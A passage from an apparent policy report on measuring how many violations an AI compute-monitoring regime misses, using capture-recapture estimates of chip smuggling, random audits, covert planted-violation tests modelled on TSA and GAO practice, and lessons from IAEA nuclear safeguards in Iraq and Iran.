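Capture-recapture is a way to estimate hidden cases from the overlap between two searches. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose prosecutors have a list of 12 smuggling schemes, journalists have a list of 10, and four schemes are on both. The prosecutors found four of the journalists' ten, so they seem to find about 40 per cent of all schemes. If their 12 are 40 per cent of the total, there are 30:

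estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

The two lists contain 18 different schemes, so another 12 would be unknown to everyone. This calculation estimates the detection rate from the data, unlike Epoch AI's, but it is imprecise with so few cases. The estimated total would have been 60 if the lists had shared two schemes, and 20 if they had shared six.

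The formula assumes that a scheme's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other, but journalists can learn of schemes from indictments. If three of the four schemes on both lists are on the journalists' list only because journalists followed up the prosecutors' charges, the journalists independently found seven schemes, one of which the prosecutors also found. The estimate then becomes 12 × 7 ÷ 1, or 84. Large schemes cause a similar problem because both groups are more likely to notice them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

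The formula also assumes that every scheme has some chance of being found. If another 20 schemes use a method that neither prosecutors nor journalists can detect, the lists and their overlap stay the same. The formula still gives 30, but the true total is 50.

Even a correct count of schemes would leave the number of chips uncertain. The average case in Epoch AI's table has 23,500 H100-equivalents, but the median case has about 2,200. Twelve hidden schemes would add 282,000 H100-equivalents if they were like the average and 26,000 if they were like the median.

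Nobody has published a capture-recapture estimate of chip smuggling, and the existing lists are poorly suited to one. Five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's tables because single news reports described both ends of the trade, not because two separate searches found them. C4ADS (2026) searched trade and government records, as described earlier, and counted 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million and at least 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes bought in about six months. It also studied Megaspeed, but the press had already identified that company. A better test would match serial numbers, for instance between chips that fail location verification and chips that turn up for sale in China.

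### Random audits and the tax gap

Investigators normally look where they expect to find something, so their results do not represent the whole population. Random audits avoid this bias. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses them to measure the tax gap, the difference between the tax that people owe and the tax they pay on time. Through its National Research Program, the IRS examines a random sample of tax returns, including many that look ordinary, and uses the errors it finds to estimate the total for all taxpayers.

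The same could be done for exported chips if BIS had a list of them. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed a registry from which BIS would pick chips at random every two weeks and ask their owners to show that they still had them. If 10 of 1,000 chips picked from a registry of a million were missing, the best estimate would be 10,000 missing in total, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5,000 to 18,000. This range is much narrower than that of any of the smuggling estimates, and calculating it doesn't require a detection rate from another crime.

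Inspections would also be fairly cheap. CNAS calculated that 229 inspections would give 90 per cent confidence that fewer than 10,000 of a million chips were missing. A programme with 500 inspections a year would cost about $10.9 million, and one with 5,000 about $11.8 million, because most of the cost is staff. However, the low cost depends on owners sending in their chips by post, which CSET's later comparison found insufficiently secure.

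Random audits still miss two kinds of violation. The first is any violation the auditor fails to notice during the audit. The IRS corrects for this statistically by comparing examiners. If some regularly find more hidden income than others on similar returns, the difference indicates how much the others overlook. But this comparison can't reveal income even the best examiner never finds, such as money in a foreign account under someone else's name. In the chip example, if 20,000 chips were missing but half had been replaced with convincing substitutes that passed inspection, the audits would still give an estimate of 10,000.

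A sample of tax returns leaves out people who don't file, so the IRS has to estimate what they owe from other records. A regulator would likewise have to use other records to estimate how many chips are outside the registry. For example, a registry that begins in 2027 would contain no record of chips that smugglers moved in 2024.

### Few, large and hidden

Statistical methods can help estimate smuggling because it involves hundreds of thousands of chips and dozens of sellers. They are less useful for prohibited training runs, since there might be only one or two in a decade.

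Epoch AI's first method fails if nobody has caught a violator, because zero known cases divided by any detection rate is zero. Such a record proves little, as the section on the no-undetected-training criterion showed. A single known case barely helps. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, one detected run gives an estimate of four in all, but it is compatible with as many as 17. Capture-recapture is also unreliable when there are few violations. If there were three hidden runs, two search teams might each find one, but probably not the same one. The formula would then divide by the number of runs that both teams found, which is zero.

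The resale method has no equivalent for secret training runs, since nobody advertises them. But ChinaTalk also published an estimate based on use, which calculates how much computing capacity China would need to train and serve its known models. ChinaTalk reports that both methods gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A regulator could similarly check whether a developer's declared runs can account for the models it has released. This check would not reveal a model that the developer keeps to itself, and it is too coarse to detect a single run. If smuggling had been twice as high as ChinaTalk estimated, the total would have risen to about 3.25 million, well within the stated range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

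Random audits carry over best to compute monitoring, at least for declared sites, where inspectors can sample chips and check what they have been used for. To find undeclared clusters, inspectors would need to sample from a different list, such as all buildings with enough power and cooling to house one. Suppose there are 1,325 such buildings, and inspectors visit 300 at random and find nothing. They could then be 95 per cent confident that the rest contain no more than 11 hidden clusters. That would be an excellent result for a tax authority, but one cluster is enough for a prohibited run. Inspectors would have to visit 95 per cent of the buildings to rule out even one hidden cluster with the same confidence.

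The smuggling estimates are most useful to a compute monitoring regime for showing how many large training runs the smuggled chips could support. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,000 H100s, so Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for 20 such runs at once, with a range of 9 to 50 across its interval. The real number of runs is probably much lower, because the chips are spread among many owners and ChinaTalk doubts how usable they are in large clusters without Nvidia's technical support.

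## Testing the regime with planted violations

Epoch AI had to borrow a detection rate from tax evasion because nobody knew how many chips smugglers had moved. A regulator can avoid this problem by arranging some violations itself. If a test team sets up 20 prohibited runs and inspectors find 15 of them in time, the regime has missed a quarter:

miss rate = planted violations not detected by the deadline ÷ all planted violations

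The denominator is certain, because the test team created every case in it.

### What to plant

A regime needs a different test for each route a violator might take.

To test monitoring at known sites, a small test panel can permit a developer to carry out a training run without declaring it to the inspectors. The developer could use a run it was already planning and declare it to the panel instead, so the test would cost little beyond administration. A run carried out only for the test would be expensive. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, or $138 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

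To test location checks, an owner can move some chips without notice while the panel measures how long the regime takes to react. This is the cheapest test, and a regulator could already try it on Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence with a few dozen chips. Pings are designed to catch chips sent to another country, but a move across town is probably within their margin of error.

A company can test the search for hidden capacity by installing a cluster in a building that is not on the regime's list. A thousand H100s would cost about $30 million at the price used earlier, though the company could put them to ordinary use afterwards. Electric heaters with the same power draw and cooling equipment would cost less, but they would test only detection through satellite images and electricity records, not the tracing of chips. The test should begin when the company buys the chips, since sales records are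 one way to find a hidden cluster.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested controls on buying radioactive material. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes how its investigators placed orders through shell companies with fraudulent licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* says that two vendors accepted the orders, but a third order failed because the licence was recognised as a fake. HSToday reported that the two purchases also showed that a buyer might collect a more dangerous quantity through several small orders. A developer who divides a training run among cloud providers exploits the same kind of gap.

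### Keeping the test blind

Inspectors who know a test is under way will look harder than usual. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which handles screening at about 440 US airports, has unintentionally measured this effect. It sends undercover testers through security with simulated bombs and other forbidden items. Local airport staff organise some of these tests, and a travelling team from headquarters repeats the same scenarios.

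GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared the two sets of results, using about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In all three half-year periods, the local tests at checkpoints produced higher detection rates, by more than TSA's own limit for reliable data. GAO's auditors saw some likely reasons for the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener told them that staff often recognised a test because officials always used the same bag. For checked baggage, the gap stayed within the limit, perhaps because the screeners there don't meet the tester.

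TSA had been reporting the local detection rates to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of performance. A compute regulator that let each regional office organise its own tests could easily make the same mistake.

A separate TSA office, called Inspection, redesigned its tests in 2016 to prevent such leaks:

- The airport's security director learns of the test only just before it starts.
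- Testers go through several checkpoints at the same time and leave after the first round, because news of a test spreads quickly.
- Testers cannot return to the same airport within a set period.
- Statisticians choose airports at random from the relevant size categories.
- Headquarters staff build all the test items and hide them in the same way each time.
- The office decides which results it will exclude before testing begins.

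Most of these rules would also apply to compute monitoring. The panel could draw sites by lottery, start several tests on the same day and tell nobody in the inspectorate. Secrecy is harder to keep at the site, because a developer cannot train a large model without its engineers knowing. If those engineers normally deal with the inspectors, the panel would need to limit which of them know that the run is undeclared.

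The rule on exclusions protects against discarding missed runs after the results are known. Suppose a regime misses 4 of 34 planted runs, and the regulator then excludes those four as unrealistic. The published miss rate would be zero instead of 12 per cent. The panel should therefore write down in advance what counts as a detection, how long the regime has to make one, and which accidents would void a test, such as a hardware fault that ends the run on its third day.

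### Stopping a test before it causes a dispute

GAO's purchases of radioactive material show one way to end a test safely, which is to stop before taking possession. PBS (2007) reported an operation in which the investigators cancelled their orders before delivery. In a later operation, they refused the shipment at the door and it went back to the sender. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not learn of the later operation until March 2022, about two years after GAO began setting up companies for it.

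An undeclared training run could do more diplomatic damage, because inspectors who find it may report a treaty violation to a rival government. A safe procedure might be:

1. Before the run starts, the panel seals a record of its site, size, dates and purpose, and publishes a hash of that record. The hash reveals nothing, but proves later that nobody changed the record.
2. The developer trains a model that the regime would have permitted, or deletes the model at the end.
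3. When inspectors are ready to accuse the site, they must first notify one designated official outside the team under test. That official asks the panel whether the run is a test, and if it is, the panel records the time and reveals it.
4. If nobody has raised an accusation by the deadline, the panel ends the test and counts a miss.

The sealed record also prevents a real violator from claiming, once caught, that the run was only a test. Until the panel says whether a violation was planted, inspectors have to treat every finding as real, or they might dismiss a genuine violation as a test.

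*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between rival states, proposes an agreed escalation procedure that always ends by attributing an anomaly to either technical error or malice. A regime with planted tests would need to add a third possibility, that the anomaly was itself a test. The procedure would also not test whether governments would act on an accusation.

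### Counting false alarms in the same test

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, so the panel also needs to include innocent cases and score them in the same way. It might choose 60 sites, arrange undeclared runs at 30 and confirm that the other 30 are doing only permitted work, without telling the inspectors which are which. If the inspectors flagged all 30 undeclared runs and 12 of the innocent sites, the regime would have a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent.

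The panel has to control or check what happens at the sites without planted runs. If it assumed those sites were innocent, it would record the discovery of a real violation there as a false alarm.

False alarms can also show whether the test was blind. If inspectors normally raise two false alarms a month and raise nine during the test, they probably suspected a test, and their detection rate will overstate how well they ordinarily perform.

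### The bound from tests without a miss

Passing every test does not show that the miss rate is zero. As with the earlier recordings that raised no false alarm, it only puts an upper limit on the rate. The 95 per cent bound is the miss rate at which a regime would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing all n independent tests:

upper bound on miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

Thirty tests without a miss give a bound of about 10 per cent, and 300 give a bound of about 1 per cent. The bound rises quickly if there are any misses:

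| Tests | Misses | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 3.3% | 15% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% | 24% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 1% | 2.6% |

For the kinds of run that the panel planted, thirty successes would be enough to meet the standard suggested earlier, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a prohibited run within 30 days. They would also make a clean enforcement record much more informative.

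A regime has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of getting through 30 tests without a miss. One that misses 5 per cent of violations meets a 10 per cent limit, but has only a 21 per cent chance of passing. One that misses 1 per cent has a 74 per cent chance. A regulator that wants to treat good regimes fairly should therefore run more tests and allow a few misses.

The tests also have to be independent. Thirty planted runs at one site, all monitored by the same power meter, may all be detected or all be missed. If 300 tests came in groups of ten with identical results in each group, they would carry no more information than 30 tests, and the bound would be 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

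### Results from airports, borders and public buildings

Official audits have published the designs of several covert testing programmes in the United States, but not always the results.

| What testers tried to do | Tests | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Carry forbidden items through airport security, fiscal year 2017 | about 12,000 | Classified |
| Bring radioactive sources through border posts and checkpoints, 2006–2013 | 144 | Redacted |
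| Carry weapons into federal buildings (GAO's tests) | 27 | 13 missed |
| Carry prohibited items into federal buildings (the guard agency's own tests), 2020–2023 | 488 | About half missed |
| Carry a weapon into veterans' medical facilities, 2025 | 30 | All 30 missed |
| Buy radioactive material with forged licences, from 2020 | 3 | 2 orders succeeded |

The federal building tests show that a count of detections reveals little about the share of violations caught. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) found that contract guards had detected more than 750,000 prohibited items over four years, but the guards caught only about half of the items that testers carried in. The Federal Protective Service's test records were also unreliable. GAO discarded 41 of 529 cases, partly because some did not describe a test, and found similar outcomes recorded as a pass in one case and a failure in another.

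The formula above also gives an upper limit on the detection rate at the veterans' facilities. If GAO had picked the 30 sites at random, zero detections would imply with 95 per cent confidence that guards detect fewer than 10 per cent of such weapons. Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze* (2026) explains some of the failures. Only two of the buildings had metal detectors, and one was switched off. The other sounded an alarm, which a test of the detector alone would have counted as a success, but the officers ignored it.

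For this reason, the best tests cover every step from the first signal to the response. *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015) describes airport tests that assessed checkpoints as complete systems and found failures in technology, procedures and human performance. Customs officials counted a border test as a success only if officers both detected the radioactive source and intercepted it. For a compute regime, a test in which a power meter flags a planted run should count as a success only if an inspector follows up before the deadline.

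The border programme shows why test locations should be chosen at random. Customs tested 86 of 655 possible locations over eight years but did not choose them at random, so the results apply only to those locations. It carried out 31 per cent of the tests at inland checkpoints, which made up only 5 per cent of the locations. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2014) calculated that 85 random tests a year would have estimated the national success rate to within 10 percentage points, and 243 to within 5. Customs replied that it could not afford a statistically valid sample, with a budget of $1 million over five years for covert tests of all kinds.

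### Violations unlike the planted ones

The bound holds only for violations like those in the tests. If a regime detects 300 undisguised runs on 32,000 chips each, a regulator learns almost nothing about whether it would detect a disguised run or a cluster of 320 chips. Random selection doesn't solve this, because a panel can draw sites at random from a list but has no list of the methods that future violators will use.

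Testing programmes tend to avoid the hardest cases. According to GAO, customs officials did not run covert tests beyond the technical limits of their radiation detectors or against the system's known weaknesses. TSA's risk assessment for 2016 included 20 attack scenarios that used the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, but only one of the 30 scenarios that its Security Operations office planned for 2017 tested those lanes. At the veterans' facilities, by contrast, GAO's tests related to weaknesses that the department had already identified (GAO, 2026). The zero detection rate there is therefore a poor estimate of how the guards would handle an average threat, but a fairly good guide to what a well-informed attacker could do.

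Independent teams help because a regime's designers are likely to plant the violations they had in mind when they designed it. The testers' skill affects how to interpret the result. Roth's testers were ordinary auditors without special knowledge or training, so their success suggested that a capable attacker would also succeed. If the screeners had caught them all, the result would have shown much less, because an expert might still have got through. Tests of a compute regime can therefore provide reassurance against a rival state only if the testers have skill and resources comparable to that state's.

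Tests at several scales show where detection starts to fail. A panel might plant 30 clusters each of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 chips, 120 tests in all, and publish a separate miss rate for each size. If the regime missed none of the 30 at a given size, the results would support an upper bound of 10 per cent on the miss rate at that size. Pooling the results could hide a complete failure at the smallest size if the regime did well at the others. The violations that are hardest to find also take the least compute to plant. Thirty runs of 10^24 FLOP would take about 21 million H100-hours in total, less than a third of what a single run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

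Repeated rounds show whether the regime is improving only if the tests change. Once inspectors have learned from a planted violation, planting the same one again measures only how well they learned that case. TSA's Inspection office excludes results from screeners who have already been tested with the same item. A compute regulator could go further and publish the miss rate for methods new to the regime. If independent teams introduced ten new methods over several rounds and the regime missed four on first use, that 40 per cent miss rate would better predict its performance on the next new method than a perfect score on the same ten after repairs. The laboratory tests of training classifiers described earlier found a similar gap between new and familiar disguises.

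Repeating the tests can also show a lack of progress. Roth reported that TSA had not improved its screening of checked baggage between tests in 2009 and 2014, despite spending more than $550 million in between.

### Trials of compute monitoring so far

Most adversarial exercises proposed for AI verification would take place on paper. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recommends red-teaming, in which one group plays the violator. Researchers would think of a way to hide a training run or data centre, look for verification methods that would detect it, and then try to defeat those methods. This could identify weaknesses with few resources and help a panel decide which violations to plant. It cannot produce a miss rate, because nobody runs the instruments or inspects a site.

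*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (June 2026), the working draft on mutually trusted chips, is also at an early stage. Its author hopes to improve the design through red-teaming "on the drawing board" before testing it in the laboratory. The draft calls for tests to identify typical false positives and their causes, since an agreement could collapse if the parties treated every technical fault as a violation.

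As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a full-scale trial. Such a trial would need a complete regime, and no government runs one. The closest substitutes, covered in earlier sections, are experiments on single chips and small clusters and simulations of larger sites. A government might have tested its own intelligence methods in secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verification of AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort, so a trial at a few volunteer sites could happen fairly soon.

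### Secrecy between rival states

Even within one country, agencies keep test results secret because a list of misses would help an attacker. Roth told senators that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports tested, but the detection rates were classified. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) publicly identifies weaknesses in screeners' performance and in equipment but gives no rates. Publishing results only after an agency has fixed the weaknesses could mean waiting years. TSA's Inspection office had submitted nine weaknesses to a formal repair process since 2015, but by September 2018 the process had resolved none of them.

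Rival states also have opposite reasons to hide the results. Suppose the United States plants a cluster on its own territory to test whether China can find it. If China misses it, the United States has discovered a way to cheat and may prefer not to mention it. If China finds it by satellite or through an informant, it may stay silent because announcing the discovery could reveal how good its intelligence is. The successful detection would then look like a miss.

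Selective disclosure can badly distort the result. If a state plants 30 violations, its rival misses 10, and the state reports only the other 20, the published record shows no misses in 20 tests. That would imply a miss rate below 14 per cent when the observed rate was 33 per cent. The parties could prevent this by registering every test with a neutral panel beforehand and counting any withheld result as a miss.

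The panel could also protect both sides' secrets by comparing two sealed lists. The host would submit the locations of its planted violations, and the verifier would submit the sites it suspects. The panel would publish only the totals, for instance that the verifier's list included 24 of the 30 planted violations and 9 other sites. Those 9 could be false alarms or real violations, so the verifier would still have to investigate them. Existing cryptographic methods for counting the overlap between two secret lists could reduce the need to trust the panel. Neither side would learn which violations had escaped detection, so the verifier would not know what to fix.

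Registration cannot stop a state from running further tests in private. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that an attacker could build a replica of the verification equipment, practise on it and use only the attacks that proved reliable. The attacker would still have to get past every layer of the real system at once. But a state that had practised would know more about the regime's weaknesses than the panel does, so its chance of escaping detection could be far higher than the published miss rate.

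## What nuclear monitoring measured and what it missed

Nuclear monitoring, unlike any compute monitoring regime, has existed long enough for violations it missed to come to light. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars all its members except five recognised nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. The members it bars must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA set numerical targets for these checks, which it calls safeguards, and in a few countries outsiders later learned what the inspectors had missed.

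### Targets based on the time needed to make a weapon

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. Like the threshold in a compute regime, a significant quantity sets the size of violation that inspectors must be able to detect.

Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal components for a weapon. The IAEA's estimates assume the worst, which is that the state has already tested the process and built all the non-nuclear parts. A timeliness detection goal is a target for the time between the removal of a significant quantity and its detection. In an earlier edition of the glossary, the IAEA (2002) set these goals to correspond roughly to the conversion times:

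| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

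Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. The goal for detecting diverted low-enriched uranium allows more time because a state would have to enrich it further before using it in a weapon.

The last two columns match only loosely. A state that took plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could have its components ready about three weeks before the next one. The goals are also performance targets for how often and how intensively inspectors work (IAEA, 2025), not measurements of detection latency. An inspectorate can therefore meet a one-month goal by visiting every month, even if it would not notice a theft.

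For the detection probability, the IAEA's sampling plans used two levels, 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low"). The number of items to check is:

sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing a violation, and D is the smallest number of items a state would have to tamper with to obtain a significant quantity. In a store of 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium each, a state would have to empty at least eight, so D is 8. Inspectors would need to check 251 containers for a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one, and 28 for a 20 per cent chance. They cannot do this calculation for an undeclared store because they do not know N.

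### Material unaccounted for

Inspectors can count fuel rods, but a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, handles it in bulk, so the operator has to weigh and sample it. At such plants, the IAEA compares the amount that should be there according to the books with the amount the operator measures:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

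If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, adds 1,000 kg, ships 980 kg and measures 113 kg at the end, 7 kg is unaccounted for. That is almost a significant quantity, but it doesn't mean anyone has taken it. Every measurement has some error, so even a plant that has lost nothing will almost always show a small loss or gain.

The IAEA expects a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.2 per cent at uranium enrichment plants, 1 per cent at plutonium reprocessing plants and 25 per cent for separately stored waste. At a reprocessing plant that handles 1,000 kg, the typical error is therefore about 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. Even if no plutonium were diverted, a plant of that size would show a discrepancy of more than 10 kg in about a third of accounting periods.

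The table shows how often the accounts alone would reveal a loss of 8 kg. It assumes normally distributed errors and an alarm level that gives an honest plant a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

| Plutonium handled per accounting period | Typical error | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 250 kg | 2.5 kg | 94% |
| 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 20% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 6% |

At the largest plant, an alarm would be barely more likely in a year with a theft than in a year without one. More frequent accounting improves detection. If the 1,000 kg plant balanced its accounts every quarter, it would have a 94 per cent chance of detecting 8 kg that went missing in a single quarter, but also a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year without theft. The IAEA supplements the accounts with seals and cameras, which do not depend on the accuracy of the scales.

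### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. They mainly checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site.

The results of safeguards in Iraq were reassuring. After Israel bombed one of Iraq's reactors in 1981, the IAEA's board expressed continuing confidence in safeguards, according to Gruemm, a deputy director general of the agency. Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, notes that on 27 November 1990 the IAEA announced that it could account for all the safeguarded material in Iraq.

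That announcement appears to have been true. When inspectors returned in May 1991, after the Gulf War, they located the material they had been tracking, including highly enriched fuel that Iraq had buried in farmland during the bombing. But they also found signs of a much larger programme. Iraq said a site at Tarmiya made transformers, but the site's electricity supply was far too large for that. In the following weeks, inspectors photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying enrichment equipment away from a military camp.

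On 7 July 1991, just over seven months after the IAEA's announcement, Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enriching uranium. It also had nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, or about 40 significant quantities at 10 tonnes each.

Baute (2004) says in *Timeline Iraq* that Iraq's programme had gone undetected for a decade and that much of it took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors had therefore been visiting the right site twice a year, but their job was to check what Iraq had declared there.

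Even the checks on declared facilities missed some plutonium production in Iraq. IAEA conference records from 1991 mention undeclared production and separation of plutonium in safeguarded facilities there. Iraq put the amount at six grams, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, so a goal based on significant quantities would not have required inspectors to notice it. The IAEA's later inspection goal also covers any undeclared plutonium production at a facility, however small.

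The mistake was to treat a result about declared material as a result about the whole country. Suppose an observer in 1990 put the chance that Iraq had a secret weapons programme at 50 per cent. If inspections had a 90 per cent chance of detecting such a programme, a clean report would lower the probability to 9 per cent. If they could not detect one outside the declared facilities, the report should have left the probability of an undeclared programme unchanged.

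Twelve years later, inspectors again found no nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and this time they were right. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its programme. Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, reports that nothing found after the invasion contradicted this. Because the inspectors could now go anywhere at any time and already knew a great deal about the earlier programme, their clean report was much stronger evidence than the 1990 report, though it did not prevent the war.

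### From correct to complete declarations

In 1993 the IAEA started a reform called Programme 93+2 to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. It led to the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more locations, but only in states that accept it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) attributes the reform to similar problems in Iraq and North Korea.

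Inspectors also began wiping surfaces and analysing the dust for particles of nuclear material, which Baute considers one of the most effective nuclear verification tools. Analysts now study the plausible routes by which each state could obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material, including routes through undeclared plants. This resembles the rule that a compute regime should be judged by its weakest route.

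For states with an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can draw a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 137 states that had both a protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them, and for 61 others it could reach a conclusion only about declared material. The distinction is useful because readers can see whether a state's clean record covers all its nuclear material or only what it declared. The broader conclusion is still a judgement rather than a measured probability, because it rests on finding no indications of undeclared activity.

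### How long covert programmes stayed hidden

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom, is one of the better-documented later cases. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before Western leaders revealed it publicly. Iran said that it had begun the project in the second half of 2007, but satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The plant started enriching uranium in December 2011. Its detection latency depends on which of these dates counts as the start:

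| Clock starts at | Time until September 2009 |
|---|---|
| First construction visible at the site | about 7 years |
| Construction resumes | about 3 years |
| Iran's stated start of the project | about 2 years |
| First enrichment | minus 2 years |

For a regime that aims to stop a plant from operating, this was a success with more than two years to spare. But American officials said their intelligence agencies had been watching the site for years, so the IAEA took longer to detect it than they did.

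A violation can stay out of the record until the violator confesses, as South Africa's nuclear weapons programme did. The programme was active in the 1980s and produced seven nuclear explosive devices, which the government had secretly dismantled by 1991, according to SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute. The government disclosed them in 1993. If it had said nothing, the programme might not appear in any list of latencies.

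A list of discovered covert nuclear programmes leaves out undiscovered ones, especially recent ones, just as an average over detected training runs leaves out undetected runs. Suppose half of all covert programmes take 3 years to discover and half take 15. Ten years after a group of them began, a researcher would know only about those discovered after 3 years and calculate an average latency of 3 years, when the true average is 9.

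A finding can also remain unresolved for decades. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA (2025) linked three undeclared locations to a programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and Iran had still not given a credible explanation for the material and activities there.

Monitoring can also leave gaps that inspectors know about. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

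The IAEA has also been unable to check Iran's uranium stockpile since the attacks (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*). PBS News' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium* puts it at 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, or roughly ten significant quantities. The timeliness goal for such material is one month, but by November 2026 inspectors had had no access for 17 months.

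Inspectors who regain access cannot always find out what they missed. Stricker (2025) quotes the IAEA as saying that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and would not be able to recover it. A compute regime would have the same problem if a large site stopped reporting for three months. Inspectors could count the chips afterwards, but they might not be able to establish what the chips had been used for in the meantime.

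### Test-ban monitoring and the number of inspections

The instruments that monitor a ban on nuclear tests constantly record events of known size, an advantage the IAEA lacked in Iraq. The monitoring network has 337 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. Its seismic stations pick up earthquakes and mining explosions as well as nuclear tests. Local stations provide an independent list of these events, so analysts can check how many the global network detected.

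Suppose local stations record 200 events at each of three magnitudes, and the global network detects 198 of them at magnitude 4, 180 at magnitude 3.5 and 90 at magnitude 3. Its 90 per cent detection threshold is then magnitude 3.5. A miss rate from planted tests of different sizes is calculated the same way, but here most of the events occur naturally or through mining, so nobody has to stage them.

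Real nuclear tests provide a further check. The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was smaller than that, and stations as far away as South America recorded it.

Concealment can raise the detection threshold considerably. In a 1966 American experiment, one method reduced an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of about 70, but the experiment did not show whether a state could use that method for a large test without anyone noticing. Daley describes how opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters emphasised the practical difficulties and the risk of getting caught.

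Detecting an event is also easier than identifying it. In 1963, seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, which led to the American-Soviet dispute, mentioned earlier, over three or seven on-site inspections a year. The value of either number depended on how many unexplained events there were. If one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test, the chance of finding it would be:

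| Unexplained events per year | 3 inspections | 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 7% |
| 20 | 15% | 35% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% |

Cutting the unexplained events from 100 to 20 would have helped more than raising the number of inspections from three to seven. The same applies to a compute regime whose inspectors have more alarms than they can investigate. In practice, inspectors would visit the most suspicious events first, so these figures are probably too low.

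The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures, and inspections offered opportunities for spying. They never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed later in 1963 left out underground tests, which most needed inspections. A compute agreement could similarly end up banning only the training runs that are easy to verify.

### Applying the lessons to compute

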